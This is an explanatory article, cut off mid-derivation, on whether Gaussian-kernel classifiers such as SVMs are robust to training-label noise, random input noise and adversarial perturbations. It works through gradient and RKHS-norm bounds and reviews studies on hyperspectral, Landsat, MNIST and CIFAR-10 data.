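# Gaussian kernel methods and their reported robustness to input noise: evidence and explanations

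## What is a Gaussian-kernel classifier, and what does robustness to noise mean?

A Gaussian-kernel classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns an input to a class by comparing it with labelled training examples. It measures how similar the input is to each example, multiplies each similarity by a learned weight, and adds up the results. The best-known model of this kind is the support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which was a standard tool for classifying images and tabular data before deep neural networks replaced it for much of that work. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* that interest in kernel methods has since revived, partly because neural networks behave approximately like kernel machines under certain conditions.

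People who work with these classifiers often describe them as robust to noise. This can mean robustness to mistakes in the training data, to random disturbance of the inputs the classifier receives after training, or to deliberate tampering with those inputs. A classifier may be robust to one of these but not to another.

### Weighted similarities

The Gaussian kernel, also known as the radial basis function or RBF kernel, gives two inputs x and z the similarity

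k(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), with γ = 1/(2σ²).

An input is a list of numbers called features (one per pixel for a greyscale image), and ‖x − z‖ is the straight-line distance between inputs x and z. Identical inputs have similarity 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the kernel width σ. With σ = 1, the similarity is 0.61 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and about 0.01 at distance 3. Halving the width lowers the similarity at distance 1 to 0.14. A large γ means a narrow kernel, although some papers use γ for the width itself.

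The classifier turns these similarities into a score,

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b,

where the xᵢ are the training points, the αᵢ are their weights and b is a constant that many authors leave out. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the sign of the score is the decision. With more classes there is one score per class, and the largest wins.

A toy classifier with σ = 1 and b = 0 might have two training points, (0, 0) with weight +1 and (2, 2) with weight −1. The test input (0.5, 0.5) has similarity 0.78 to the first point and 0.11 to the second, so its score is 0.67 and the decision is +1. The decision boundary is the line where the two features add up to 2, because every point on it is equally far from both training points and so has a score of zero. Far from both training points, the two similarities and the score are all close to zero, but the classifier still returns a decision.

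### Learning the weights

Training looks for the function f that minimises

(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ‖f‖².

The loss L measures how badly the score fits the label yᵢ of each of the n training points. The second term penalises complicated functions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search is over an infinite-dimensional space of functions, but the representer theorem guarantees that the best one is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training points, so only the weights need to be found.

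Three training methods that recur in the literature on robustness differ in their loss. The support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is zero once the score f(x) is on the correct side by at least 1. Training points beyond that margin get zero weight, and the rest are the "support vectors". Kernel logistic regression uses log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), which keeps falling as the score improves but never reaches zero. Kernel ridge regression uses the squared error (y − f(x))² and so treats the labels as numbers to predict. It is computationally convenient because its weights come from solving a single system of linear equations.

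For a training point with label +1, the three losses compare as follows.

| Score f(x) | Hinge (SVM) | Logistic | Squared error (ridge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 3 | 2.13 | 9 |
| −10 | 11 | 10.00 | 121 |

Squared error penalises a score of 3 even though the decision is correct. The bottom row matters more for robustness because the hinge and logistic losses grow linearly for badly wrong scores, while squared error grows quadratically.

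The usual penalty, ‖f‖, is the norm of f in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the function space that belongs to the kernel. Without the constant b, ‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). In the toy example this gives 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.018 = 1.96, so the norm is 1.40. A function that has to separate two nearby points with opposite labels needs large weights that almost cancel, so its norm is large. Since k(x, x) = 1 for the Gaussian kernel, the absolute value of the score, leaving out b, is at most ‖f‖ at every input. The norm also limits how steeply the score can change.

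### Three meanings of "robust to noise"

In statistics, a robust method is usually one whose result does not depend much on a few bad data points. Christmann and Steinwart (2007), in *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization*, studied this kind of robustness in kernel methods. They computed the influence function, which is the rate at which the learned function changes as the share of contamination at a single point (x, y) in the training data grows from zero. The bad point affects this rate through two factors, the slope of the loss at that point and the kernel function centred on x. With a Gaussian kernel, the second factor has norm 1 even when x is far from the other data, so whether the influence is bounded depends on the loss. It is bounded for logistic loss, whose slope never exceeds 1 in size, but not for squared error, whose slope grows with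 the error.

They also proved a finite-sample version for losses of limited slope. With a Gaussian kernel and a loss whose slope is at most 1, adding one arbitrary point to a sample of n − 1 points moves the learned function by at most 2/(λn) in RKHS norm. For n = 100 and λ = 0.05, a value they used in their examples, this bound is 0.4, so no prediction can shift by more than 0.4.

Their examples used 101 points scattered around a straight line, with x between −5 and 5. When they moved one point up to y = 100, the squared-error fit changed far more than the fit with a loss that grows linearly. When they added up to three identical points at x = 100, the linear-kernel fit changed a lot, but the Gaussian-kernel fit stayed stable. They also warned that where there are few or no training points, a single added point can change the prediction a lot if the function space is rich enough.

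All this concerns regression, where y can be any number. In classification the label is only +1 or −1, so the extreme output values that distort squared-error fits cannot occur. *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2004) gives conditions that bound the influence function for classifiers, with SVMs, kernel logistic regression and least squares as special cases. *Quantitative Robustness of Localized Support Vector Machines* (2019) gives the Gaussian kernel with the logistic loss as a standard case, for which the bound on the influence is 2/λ.

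Limiting the influence of any one bad point gives weak protection when a fifth of the labels are wrong. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) proves that, in a certain sense, only one loss-minimising method is immune to symmetric label noise, in which every label has the same chance of being flipped. That method is the mean classifier, which gives all training points weights of equal size. Flipping a fifth of the labels at random reduces its expected score to 60% of the original without changing its sign. SVMs and kernel logistic regression choose their weights differently and do not have this immunity.

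Random input noise disturbs the test input after training and does not depend on the classifier, much like noise from a poor sensor. A typical experiment adds independent Gaussian noise to every feature and records the fall in accuracy. Some experiments also corrupt the training data. *Structure and Regularization of Fused Objectives in Kernel Discriminant Analysis* (2026) adds noise to the training, validation and test features, with a spread of up to twice the features' average standard deviation. On a task of identifying people from photographs of their faces, one kernel method lost 35.1 percentage points of accuracy at the highest noise level and another lost 16.5. Presumably both the noisy training data and the noisy test inputs contributed to these losses, so the results do not show how either method would perform if it were trained on clean data and tested on noisy data.

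An adversarial perturbation is also a change to a test input, but someone chooses it to cause an error. In the toy classifier, the input (0.5, 0.5) lies 0.71 from the decision boundary. If it moves 0.75 in a random direction, the decision flips about 11% of the time, because only directions within 19 degrees of the shortest route reach the boundary. An adversary who knows the classifier can move the input the same distance along the shortest route, which flips the decision every time.

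If no change of length up to ε alters a decision, then random noise of length up to ε cannot alter it either. But a worst-case change of the same length may still alter a decision that survives a thousand random ones. Tolerance of corrupted training data implies neither kind of robustness, because it concerns which function the training produces, and a function that hardly depends on any single training point can still have a boundary close to many test inputs.

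### Measuring robustness at test time

A norm measures the size of a change δ to an input. The ℓ2 norm is the length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature. For example, in an image of 28 by 28 pixels (784 in all) with brightness from 0 to 1, adding 0.1 to every pixel is a change of size 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm and 2.8 in the ℓ2 norm. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of size 1 in both. A perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed, so it has to be stated together with a norm. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows the first change but not the second, while an ℓ2 budget of 1 allows only the second.

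Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under attack within a given budget. Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 images right, and an attack with ε = 0.1 finds a successful perturbation for 200 of those 950. Its ordinary accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 75%. Yadav and colleagues count an input as a failure if any change within the budget leads to a wrong answer, whether or not an attack finds it. Actual attacks miss some of these changes, so measured robust accuracy can be too high but not too low. Yadav and colleagues therefore run two attacks that use the classifier's gradients and report the lower accuracy.

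One can also measure robustness without a budget, by finding the smallest change to each input that alters the decision. In the toy example, adding 0.5 to both features of (0.5, 0.5) moves it to (1, 1), exactly on the boundary, so the smallest perturbation is 0.71 in the ℓ2 norm and 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm. For images, the altered input must also be a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1.

With thousands of training points, the boundary is curved and the smallest perturbation that changes the classification generally can't be computed exactly. A successful attack gives an upper bound on it, and a proof can give a lower bound, called a certified radius, but the gap between them is sometimes wide. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs that are correctly classified and whose smallest perturbation exceeds ε. If five correctly classified inputs have smallest perturbations of 0.2,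 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 3, robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 is 60%. The average perturbation is 1.02, but only one of the five inputs reaches it, so the average alone can overstate a classifier's robustness.

### The 2017 remark

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, presented a theorem for any classifier whose scores vary smoothly with the input. It gives a distance within which no change to an input can alter the decision. To work out this distance for kernel methods, they chose the Gaussian kernel because, they wrote, others had reported that "kernel methods with a Gaussian kernel are robust to noise".

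Hein and Andriushchenko cite nothing for this statement in either the preprint or the conference version. Only one of the conference version's 26 references is about kernels, Schölkopf and Smola's textbook *Learning with Kernels*, and they cite it elsewhere in the paper, for the connection between the RKHS norm and penalties on a function's derivatives. Nobody seems to have objected to the omission at the time. In the reviews published by NIPS (2017), which accepted the paper, one reviewer disputes two other statements about earlier work but does not mention this one.

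Existing literature could have prompted the remark. Christmann and Steinwart's results cover Gaussian kernels, among others, but concern corrupted training data. Applied studies, for instance in remote sensing, had compared methods on noisy inputs. Camps-Valls and Bruzzone (2004), in *Regularized methods for hyperspectral image classification*, found SVMs more effective than two rival methods in several respects, including robustness. A follow-up by Camps-Valls and Bruzzone (2005) looked at accuracy in noisy environments. However, these studies compare training methods, so a good result for the SVM does not show that the Gaussian kernel was responsible. We can only guess whether Hein and Andriushchenko had any of this work in mind.

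The remark probably refers to random input noise. Elsewhere, the paper says that its guarantees cover adversarial samples and also changes "due to noise or sensor failure", so it distinguishes noise from attacks. But because the paper is about adversarial manipulation, a reader could easily take the remark as a claim about adversarial robustness. It would be a poor source for that claim. Nine years later, Yadav and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet comprehensively studied how robust modern kernel machines are to adversarial examples.

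The theorem would hold even if the remark were false. The remark attributes robustness to the kernel, which is doubtful even for corrupted training data, where the theory is clearest. In regression, the same Gaussian kernel gives a bounded influence function with the logistic loss and an unbounded one with squared error. The penalty also matters, because the bound of 2/(λn) becomes a thousand times looser when λ falls from 0.05 to 0.00005, and Christmann and Steinwart used both values in their examples. To test the remark fairly, one would have to specify the kind of noise, hold the loss and the penalty fixed, report the kernel width, and compare the Gaussian kernel with an alternative.

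## How does the kernel's gradient limit the effect of a small change?

A small change δ to an input x changes the score by about ∇f(x)·δ, the sum of each feature's gradient times its change. When the gradient is short, no small change can move the score much. In a Gaussian-kernel classifier, each training point contributes one vector to the gradient, and before weighting, that vector's length cannot exceed a fixed limit. Hein and Andriushchenko did not explain the robustness they mentioned, but this limit is the natural candidate explanation. It applies to every change of a given length, whether it is random noise or deliberately chosen.

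### The gradient of a single kernel

The kernel k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) is an exponential, so its gradient is the kernel itself times the gradient of the exponent. The exponent has gradient −2γ(x − xᵢ), which gives

∇k(x, xᵢ) = −2γ(x − xᵢ) k(x, xᵢ).

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) list this formula and its counterparts for other kernels in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*. They needed it to construct attacks, because the gradient also gives the direction in which a small change has the most effect.

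The vector points from x towards the training point xᵢ, since moving that way raises the similarity. At distance r from the training point its length is 2γr·exp(−γr²). The factor r grows with distance while the exponential shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives r² = 1/(2γ), so the length peaks when the distance is exactly the kernel width σ. Its value there is √(2γ/e), or about 0.61/σ. With σ = 1 the profile looks like this:

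| Distance from training point | Similarity | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.000004 | 0.00002 |

The Gaussian kernel is flat at its peak, where an input coincides with a training point, so moving the input by 0.1 lowers the similarity by only 0.005. At distance 1, moving it 0.1 further away lowers the similarity by 0.06, twelve times as much. At distance 3, the same step lowers the similarity by 0.003.

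Far from the training point the gradient is small, but the similarity falls faster than the gradient does. The step of 0.1 therefore removes 26% of the similarity at distance 3, compared with 5% at distance 0.5. If every training point is far away, the whole score is tiny, and a tiny change may be enough to alter the decision.

### Linear and polynomial kernels

The linear kernel, ⟨x, xᵢ⟩, multiplies two inputs feature by feature and adds up the products. Its gradient with respect to x is always xᵢ, so a linear classifier has the same gradient, w = Σ αᵢxᵢ, at every input. The polynomial kernel, (⟨x, xᵢ⟩ + c)ᵖ, has gradient p(⟨x, xᵢ⟩ + c)ᵖ⁻¹xᵢ. If the degree p is above 1, this gradient can grow without limit as x grows. The next table compares the kernels' gradient lengths for one-dimensional inputs and a single training point at 1, with σ = 1 for the Gaussian kernel and with p = 3 and c =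 1 for the polynomial.

| Input | Gaussian | Linear | Cubic polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 1 | 27 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 1 | 48 |
| 11 | 0.00 | 1 | 432 |

Suppose a faulty sensor reports 11 when the true value is 1. The linear kernel rises from 1 to 11 and the cubic kernel from 8 to 1,728, while the Gaussian kernel falls from 1 to almost 0. Since a Gaussian similarity always lies between 0 and 1, no fault can change a training point's contribution to the score by more than the size of that point's weight. A fault can still reduce all the similarities to almost 0, so that the decision depends on the constant b.

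The gradient matters relative to the score, so a large gradient is not a weakness in itself. At the input 11, the cubic kernel has a gradient of 432, but its value is so high that the input would have to move 12 units to bring it to zero. Multiplying all of a classifier's weights (and b) by ten makes its gradient ten times longer without changing any of its decisions.

### Two bounds on the whole classifier

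The gradient of the score is the weighted sum of the kernel gradients, ∇f(x) = Σ αᵢ∇k(x, xᵢ), and the constant b drops out. A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, and each kernel gradient has length at most √(2γ/e). Therefore, at every input,

‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ √(2γ/e) · Σ|αᵢ|.

Training an SVM limits the size of its weights. Biggio and colleagues use the standard formulation, in which no weight can exceed a constant C in size. In terms of the training objective given earlier, C is 1/(2λn), so the sizes of the n weights add up to at most 1/(2λ), however many training points there are. With λ = 0.05 and σ = 1, the gradient's length is at most 6.1. The same limit holds for kernel logistic regression, because its loss is no steeper than the SVM's, but not for squared error.

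The second bound uses the RKHS norm instead of the individual weights. In the RKHS, each input x corresponds to the function k(x, ·), and the score at x, leaving out b, is the inner product of f with that function. The difference between two scores is then

f(x) − f(y) = ⟨f, k(x, ·) − k(y, ·)⟩.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is at most the product of the two norms. This gives |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖f‖·d(x, y), where d(x, y) is the norm of k(x, ·) − k(y, ·), or in other words the distance between the two inputs in the kernel's function space. So far the argument works for any kernel, and Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, calls the result folklore. For the Gaussian kernel,

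d(x, y)² = k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y) = 2 − 2exp(−γ‖x − y‖²).

Because 1 − e⁻ᵗ is never larger than t, the right-hand side is at most 2γ‖x − y‖². Taking the square root gives

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ √(2γ) · ‖f‖ · ‖x − y‖.

In *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels*, Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state this bound in a general form: the steepness of f is at most ‖f‖ times a constant that depends on the kernel. They then work out the constant for several kernels. For the Gaussian it is 1/σ, which equals √(2γ), a value they describe as well known. No smaller constant works for every function in the RKHS.

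Replacing d(x, y) with ‖x − y‖ makes the bound much looser for large changes. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) keeps the sharper form, which for σ = 1 is √2·‖f‖·√(1 − exp(−½‖x − y‖²)). For a change of length 0.1, this is practically the same as the simpler bound. For a change of length 3, it is 1.41‖f‖ instead of 3‖f‖, and it never exceeds √2·‖f‖.

Either the bound from the weights or the bound from the norm can be the tighter one. For example, a classifier with σ = 1 might have 100 training points with weights of +1 or −1, each many widths away from all the others. The absolute weights add up to 100, so the weight bound on the gradient is 61. The norm is √100 = 10, so the norm bound is 10. The steepest slope anywhere is only about 0.61, because no input is close to more than one training point. Both bounds are much larger because they allow for an input where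 many contributions are large and point the same way, which this classifier doesn't have.

Both bounds also measure changes in the ℓ2 norm, so for a 784-pixel image they allow an effect 28 times as large under an ℓ∞ budget as under an ℓ2 budget of the same size. With more than two classes, the same reasoning applies to the difference between two classes' scores, with αᵢ replaced by the difference between the two classes' weights.

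*Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) lists limits on d(x, y) for common kernels, so the second bound can be compared across them. For the linear kernel, d(x, y) is ‖x − y‖, so the constant is 1. For a polynomial kernel of degree above 1, no constant works for all inputs, although one exists if the inputs stay within a fixed radius. The Gaussian kernel therefore has a guarantee that these polynomial kernels lack on unbounded inputs, but the linear kernel has a guarantee of the same form. If Gaussian-kernel classifiers are more robust than linear ones, the bound can't fully explain why. Part of the reason may be that they can fit a curved boundary that stays further from the data.

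### Two training points on a line

One example is a classifier with two training points, one at 1 with weight +1 and the other at −1 with weight −1. Its kernel has γ = 0.5, so σ = 1. The score is f(x) = k(x, 1) − k(x, −1), and the decision boundary is at x = 0.

| Input x | Score | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.865 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.57 |
| 3 | 0.14 | −0.27 |

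At x = 1 the input is at the nearer training point, so that point contributes nothing to the slope. The slope of 0.27 comes entirely from the other point, two widths away. At the boundary both training points are one width away, where their gradients peak, and their contributions add up because the weights have opposite signs. The slope there is 2 × 0.607 = 1.21, which equals the first bound. The RKHS norm is √(2 − 2e⁻²) = 1.32, so the second bound is slightly looser, at 1.32.

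Moving the input from 1 to 0.9 lowers the score by 4%, from 0.865 to 0.831, while moving it from 0.1 to 0 lowers the score from 0.12 to zero. The classifier is therefore flat near its training data and steep near its boundary, which favors robustness if most test inputs resemble the training data. Hein and Andriushchenko similarly describe the ideal robust classifier as nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between the classes. Its steepest slope would therefore be a poor guide to how it treats a typical input.

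The slope at the input can mislead in the other direction, by making the decision boundary seem too far away. Dividing the score at x = 1 by the slope there gives a distance of 0.865/0.27 = 3.2. The boundary is only 1 unit away, and the estimate is too large because the slope increases between the input and the boundary. Dividing by the largest slope, 1.21, gives 0.71, and dividing by the second bound gives 0.66. Both are safe underestimates of the true distance, and the guarantees discussed later build on this kind of division. For a linear classifier, whose gradient is constant, the division gives the exact distance.

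### Where the explanation runs out

A small gradient protects an input only in proportion to its margin, the distance of the score from zero. If the gradient's length never exceeds 1, an input with a score of 0.8 can withstand any change shorter than 0.8, but an input with a score of 0.01 is only guaranteed to withstand changes shorter than 0.01. The kernel alone does not determine the margin, which depends on the training data, the loss and the penalty.

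The bounds also depend on the weights or the norm, which training can make large. Suppose the classifier has to give two training points the scores +1 and −1, with σ = 1. If the points are 2 apart, weights of ±1.16 are enough. If they are 0.1 apart, their contributions to the score almost cancel, and the weights have to be ±200. The norm and the slope between the points are then both 20. No kernel could avoid this slope, because any function that rises from −1 to +1 over a distance of 0.1 has a slope of at least 20 somewhere. A narrower kernel would require smaller weights here, but it would also raise the factor √(2γ) in both bounds.

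Noisy labels create many such pairs. *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning* (2018) proves that if even the best possible classifier would make some errors, the norm of an overfitted Gaussian-kernel classifier grows nearly exponentially with the amount of data. This holds for any training algorithm and any loss. For kernels more generally, *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) shows that fitting noisy training values almost perfectly requires a norm that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of training points.

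*Interpolating Classifiers Make Few Mistakes* (2021) suggests, by contrast, that the norms of functions that fit all their training labels exactly grow slowly if the two classes have sufficiently distinct distributions, even with some label noise. In its simplest model, the norm stays bounded. The two predictions differ sharply, but neither is needed for a trained kernel classifier, because its norm can be calculated directly from its weights.

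The penalty in the training objective limits the norm of the trained function f. The zero function has an average loss of 1 under the hinge loss or squared error, and f must do at least as well on the full objective. Hence λ‖f‖² ≤ 1, or ‖f‖ ≤ 1/√λ. This limit is 4.5 for λ = 0.05 and 141 for λ = 0.00005. Choosing λ for accuracy alone may therefore make the second bound too weak to be useful.

The norm bound on the gradient can be loose even when the norm is moderate. Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, generated 100 functions, each a sum of 100 Gaussian kernels centred on images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They drew the weights at random between −2 and 2 and set the kernel width to the median distance between images. They found that another upper limit on the gradient, computed from the function's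 partial derivatives, was significantly lower than the norm bound.

Part of that gap may be an artefact of the constant Cranko and colleagues used. They took it from *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, which gives it as the larger of 1/σ and 1. Digit images with pixels between 0 and 1 are typically much further apart than 1, so the exact constant, 1/σ, would have been well below the value they used. Random weights may also behave differently from trained ones.

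It is also an open question whether the norm explains the robustness of real classifiers. In *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2018) argue that a small RKHS norm protects against attacks because it limits how far any perturbation can move the score. They tested this idea on neural networks, where they could only approximate the norm. Penalties based on lower bounds on the norm, such as the largest score change they could find with a small perturbation, were more effective for robustness than penalties based on upper bounds. They suggest that the lower-bound penalties may better control stability around individual inputs, which a single global number cannot capture.

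Evidence from kernel machines also counts against the norm as the main explanation. The Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖/σ), has a sharp peak at zero distance. Reverdi and colleagues prove that, because of this peak, the kernel has no finite constant, so the second bound fails. Yet Yadav and colleagues found that classifiers with the Laplace kernel were also robust, and seemed to do better than Gaussian ones when trained with kernel ridge regression. Within the Matérn family, which includes both kernels, smoother kernels gave less robust classifiers.

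A modified form of the first bound holds for the Laplace kernel. Its gradient is no longer than 1/σ away from its peak, so a trained classifier with modest weights still has a limited slope. The gradient is longest right next to the training point, where the Gaussian kernel's gradient falls to zero, so the Gaussian's flat top cannot be necessary for robustness.

Yadav and colleagues also varied the penalty in kernel ridge regression. Robustness changed little except at much larger penalties, where it improved but ordinary accuracy fell. This is weaker evidence against the norm as the explanation, because a classifier that already fits its training data almost exactly may hardly change over a wide range of small penalties, and neither would its norm. The researchers leave the cause of the robustness open and mention a flatter loss landscape only as a possibility for future theoretical work.

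## How well do these classifiers withstand random noise, and why?

The limits on a classifier's gradient describe how fast its score can change in the worst possible direction, and random noise almost never takes that direction. When an input has hundreds of features, nearly all of the noise goes in directions that hardly affect the score. This is a good reason to expect Gaussian-kernel classifiers to tolerate a lot of random noise.

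There is little direct evidence that Gaussian-kernel classifiers withstand random noise. None of the experiments described here trains such a classifier on clean data, adds noise only to the test inputs, and compares the result with classifiers that differ only in their kernel. *Impacts of noise on the accuracy of hyperspectral image classification by SVM* says that researchers have studied SVMs from various perspectives but have paid less attention to noise.

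### Satellite and airborne images

Most of the tests come from remote sensing. A hyperspectral image records each patch of ground in a hundred or more narrow wavelength bands, and a classifier uses these readings to label the patch as, say, maize or woodland. In *Robust support vector method for hyperspectral data classification and knowledge discovery*, Camps-Valls, Gómez-Chova and colleagues (2004) compared SVMs with neural and fuzzy models on six images from a 128-band airborne sensor, using six classes of crop. They also added several levels of Gaussian noise to the models' inputs. They concluded that SVMs were more robust and more accurate than neural networks, although their notion of robustness also included working well without a prior selection of useful bands.

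Like the studies by Camps-Valls and Bruzzone, this one can't show what the kernel contributed. Their 2004 study compared the SVM with a kernel Fisher discriminant and a regularised radial basis function network, which are also built on kernels or similar functions, so the SVM's lead there probably came from something else.

*The Classification of Noise-Afflicted Remotely Sensed Data Using Three Machine-Learning Techniques* (2018) reports accuracies for an SVM with a Gaussian kernel. The researchers took a seven-band Landsat image of part of Thailand and labelled 4,270 pixels as forest, water, agriculture, bare land or construction. They trained an SVM, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) and a neural network on 80% of these pixels and tested them on the other 854. They rescaled each band to between 0 and 1 and added noise at levels from 40 to 10 decibels. For Gaussian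 noise, this means a standard deviation from 0.01 to 0.32 in every band.

The SVM classified about 99% of the clean test pixels correctly, and 99.2% with the weakest Gaussian noise. With the strongest, its accuracy fell to 64.5%, and it failed completely to recognise agriculture and construction. The neural network reached 65.9% at that level, and the random forest also stayed below 66%. Since more than half of the original sample was forest, a classifier that labelled every pixel "forest" would not have done much worse. All three withstood salt-and-pepper noise far better, which replaces only some readings with 0 or 1. The SVM's accuracy stayed above 90% even at the strongest level of this noise.

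The researchers call the SVM "significantly more robust" and attribute this to its boundary depending on only a few support vectors, but their figures for strong Gaussian noise don't support this claim. They also added the noise before extracting the training and test pixels, so both the training and test data were noisy. Support vectors matter for robustness to noisy training data, but they don't explain how a trained classifier responds to noisy input.

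*An Experimental Study for the Effects of Noise on Hyperspectral Imagery Classification* (Chen, Krzyzak and Qian, 2024) is a larger comparison of ten methods on three hyperspectral images. Many of the methods use an SVM but differ in how they process the image before or after applying it. The table gives the percentage accuracy of six of the methods on an image of Indiana farmland with 200 bands and 16 classes. The Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 100 or 500 in the units of the image data. Shot noise comes from counting individual photons.

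| Method | No noise | Gaussian, 100 | Gaussian, 500 | Shot noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiscale image pyramids, then SVM | 98.9 | 98.6 | 97.9 | 94.3 |
| Edge-preserving features, then SVM | 99.1 | 97.8 | 95.6 | 66.4 |
| Minimum noise fraction, then SVM | 98.4 | 96.8 | 90.1 | 80.4 |
| Principal components, then SVM | 81.7 | 78.9 | 67.4 | 31.1 |
| SVM, then random walkers | 97.2 | 89.0 | 65.7 | 24.0 |
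| Deep network on Gabor features | 98.6 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 95.1 |

The strongest Gaussian noise reduced the accuracy of one SVM-based method by 1 percentage point and another by 32. The processing around the SVM therefore mattered far more than the use of an SVM itself. Methods that combine neighbouring pixels can average out much of the noise before the data reach the SVM. Chen and colleagues do not name the kernel, and they also added noise to the whole image, including the pixels used for training.

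Christmann and Steinwart showed that a small share of bad training points can do only limited damage when the kernel is bounded, as the Gaussian is, but in these experiments the noise affected all or most of the points. Wrong labels can hurt kernel machines badly. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) compares neural networks with recursive feature machines, which are kernel machines that learn which features to use, on problems in modular arithmetic. With 32% of the training labels wrong, the kernel machines' test accuracy was 68 percentage points lower. But when the researchers gave a kernel regression the features that a network had learned from data with 16% wrong labels, it was almost perfectly accurate at every noise level, so the weakness lay mainly in the features. That regression used a Laplace kernel, so the result is weak evidence about the Gaussian kernel in particular.

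### Digits, aeroplanes and cars

In a cleaner experiment, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, 2015) trained SVMs on unperturbed images and then measured how large a change to an image was needed to alter the decision. One task was to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, with 2,000 training images from MNIST. The other was to tell aeroplanes from cars, with 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. They rescaled every image to an ℓ2 norm of 1.

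For random noise, they drew 500 random directions for each image and searched for the greatest length at which perturbations in at most 1% of them changed the decision. For adversarial perturbations, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the decision. This search can miss the shortest one, so the adversarial figures are upper bounds. The table shows averages over the training images.

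| SVM kernel | Digits: test error | Digits: adversarial | Digits: random | Photos: test error | Photos: adversarial | Photos: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 0.97 | 21.3% | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 2.15 | 15.3% | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 2.51 | 15.0% | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Gaussian, σ² = 1 | 1.1% | 0.16 | not measured | 16.0% | 0.04 | not measured |
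| Gaussian, σ² = 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.32 | not measured | 13.1% | 0.06 | not measured |

The linear SVM for digits withstood random noise with a norm almost as large as the image's, but a deliberately chosen change with a twelfth of the noise's norm was enough to alter its decision. The quadratic and cubic SVMs withstood random noise with more than twice the image's norm. On the photographs, random noise needed a norm more than 20 times that of a chosen change to alter the decision.

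Fawzi and colleagues judged the size of the adversarial figures by comparing them with the average distance from a training image to the nearest one of the other class, which was 0.72 for digits and 0.39 for photographs. The narrower Gaussian kernel did best on both tasks. Its figure for digits was 0.32, almost half that distance, which they describe as high robustness. Its figure for photographs was 0.06, about 15% of that distance, and they conclude that no classifier was robust for photographs.

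Fawzi and colleagues write that their photograph classifiers were robust to uniform random noise, a claim that covers the Gaussian-kernel SVMs, but they left the Gaussian cells blank in the noise measurements. A footnote explains that a Gaussian-kernel SVM often assigns "small pockets" of the input space to one class and everything else to the other. The tolerated noise can then be infinite for the class that covers everything else. The experiment is therefore good evidence that linear and polynomial SVMs withstand random noise but fail against deliberately chosen changes to the input, though it does not show the same for Gaussian ones.

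Fawzi and colleagues argue that classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial changes when they are too inflexible for their task. Their example uses images that each contain one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also very slightly brighter in the first class and darker in the second. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by adding up the pixels, but a faint change in overall brightness alters its decision. A change of length 0.1, chosen to fool the classifier, is enough for images of any size. For images of 2,500 pixels, random noise has to be at least 15 times as long to have the same effect. For images of four pixels, a quadratic classifier can detect the direction of the line instead, and altering its decision takes a change of length 0.71.

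Fawzi and colleagues also proved limits that apply however the classifier was trained. If a linear classifier makes no errors and the classes are balanced, its average adversarial distance is at most about half the distance between the two classes' average images. This limit is 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the photographs. The limit for quadratic classifiers is much higher, which fits the idea that flexibility helps, but they derived no such limit for Gaussian kernels.

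### What noise does to the distances

Random noise makes an input more distant from every training point, by nearly the same amount. If e is the noise, the squared distance from the noisy input to the training point xᵢ is

‖x + e − xᵢ‖² = ‖x − xᵢ‖² + ‖e‖² + 2⟨e, x − xᵢ⟩.

The term ‖e‖² is the same for every training point. Only 2⟨e, x − xᵢ⟩ differs between them, and it depends on how well the noise happens to line up with the direction to each one. Because the Gaussian kernel is an exponential, it turns this sum into a product:

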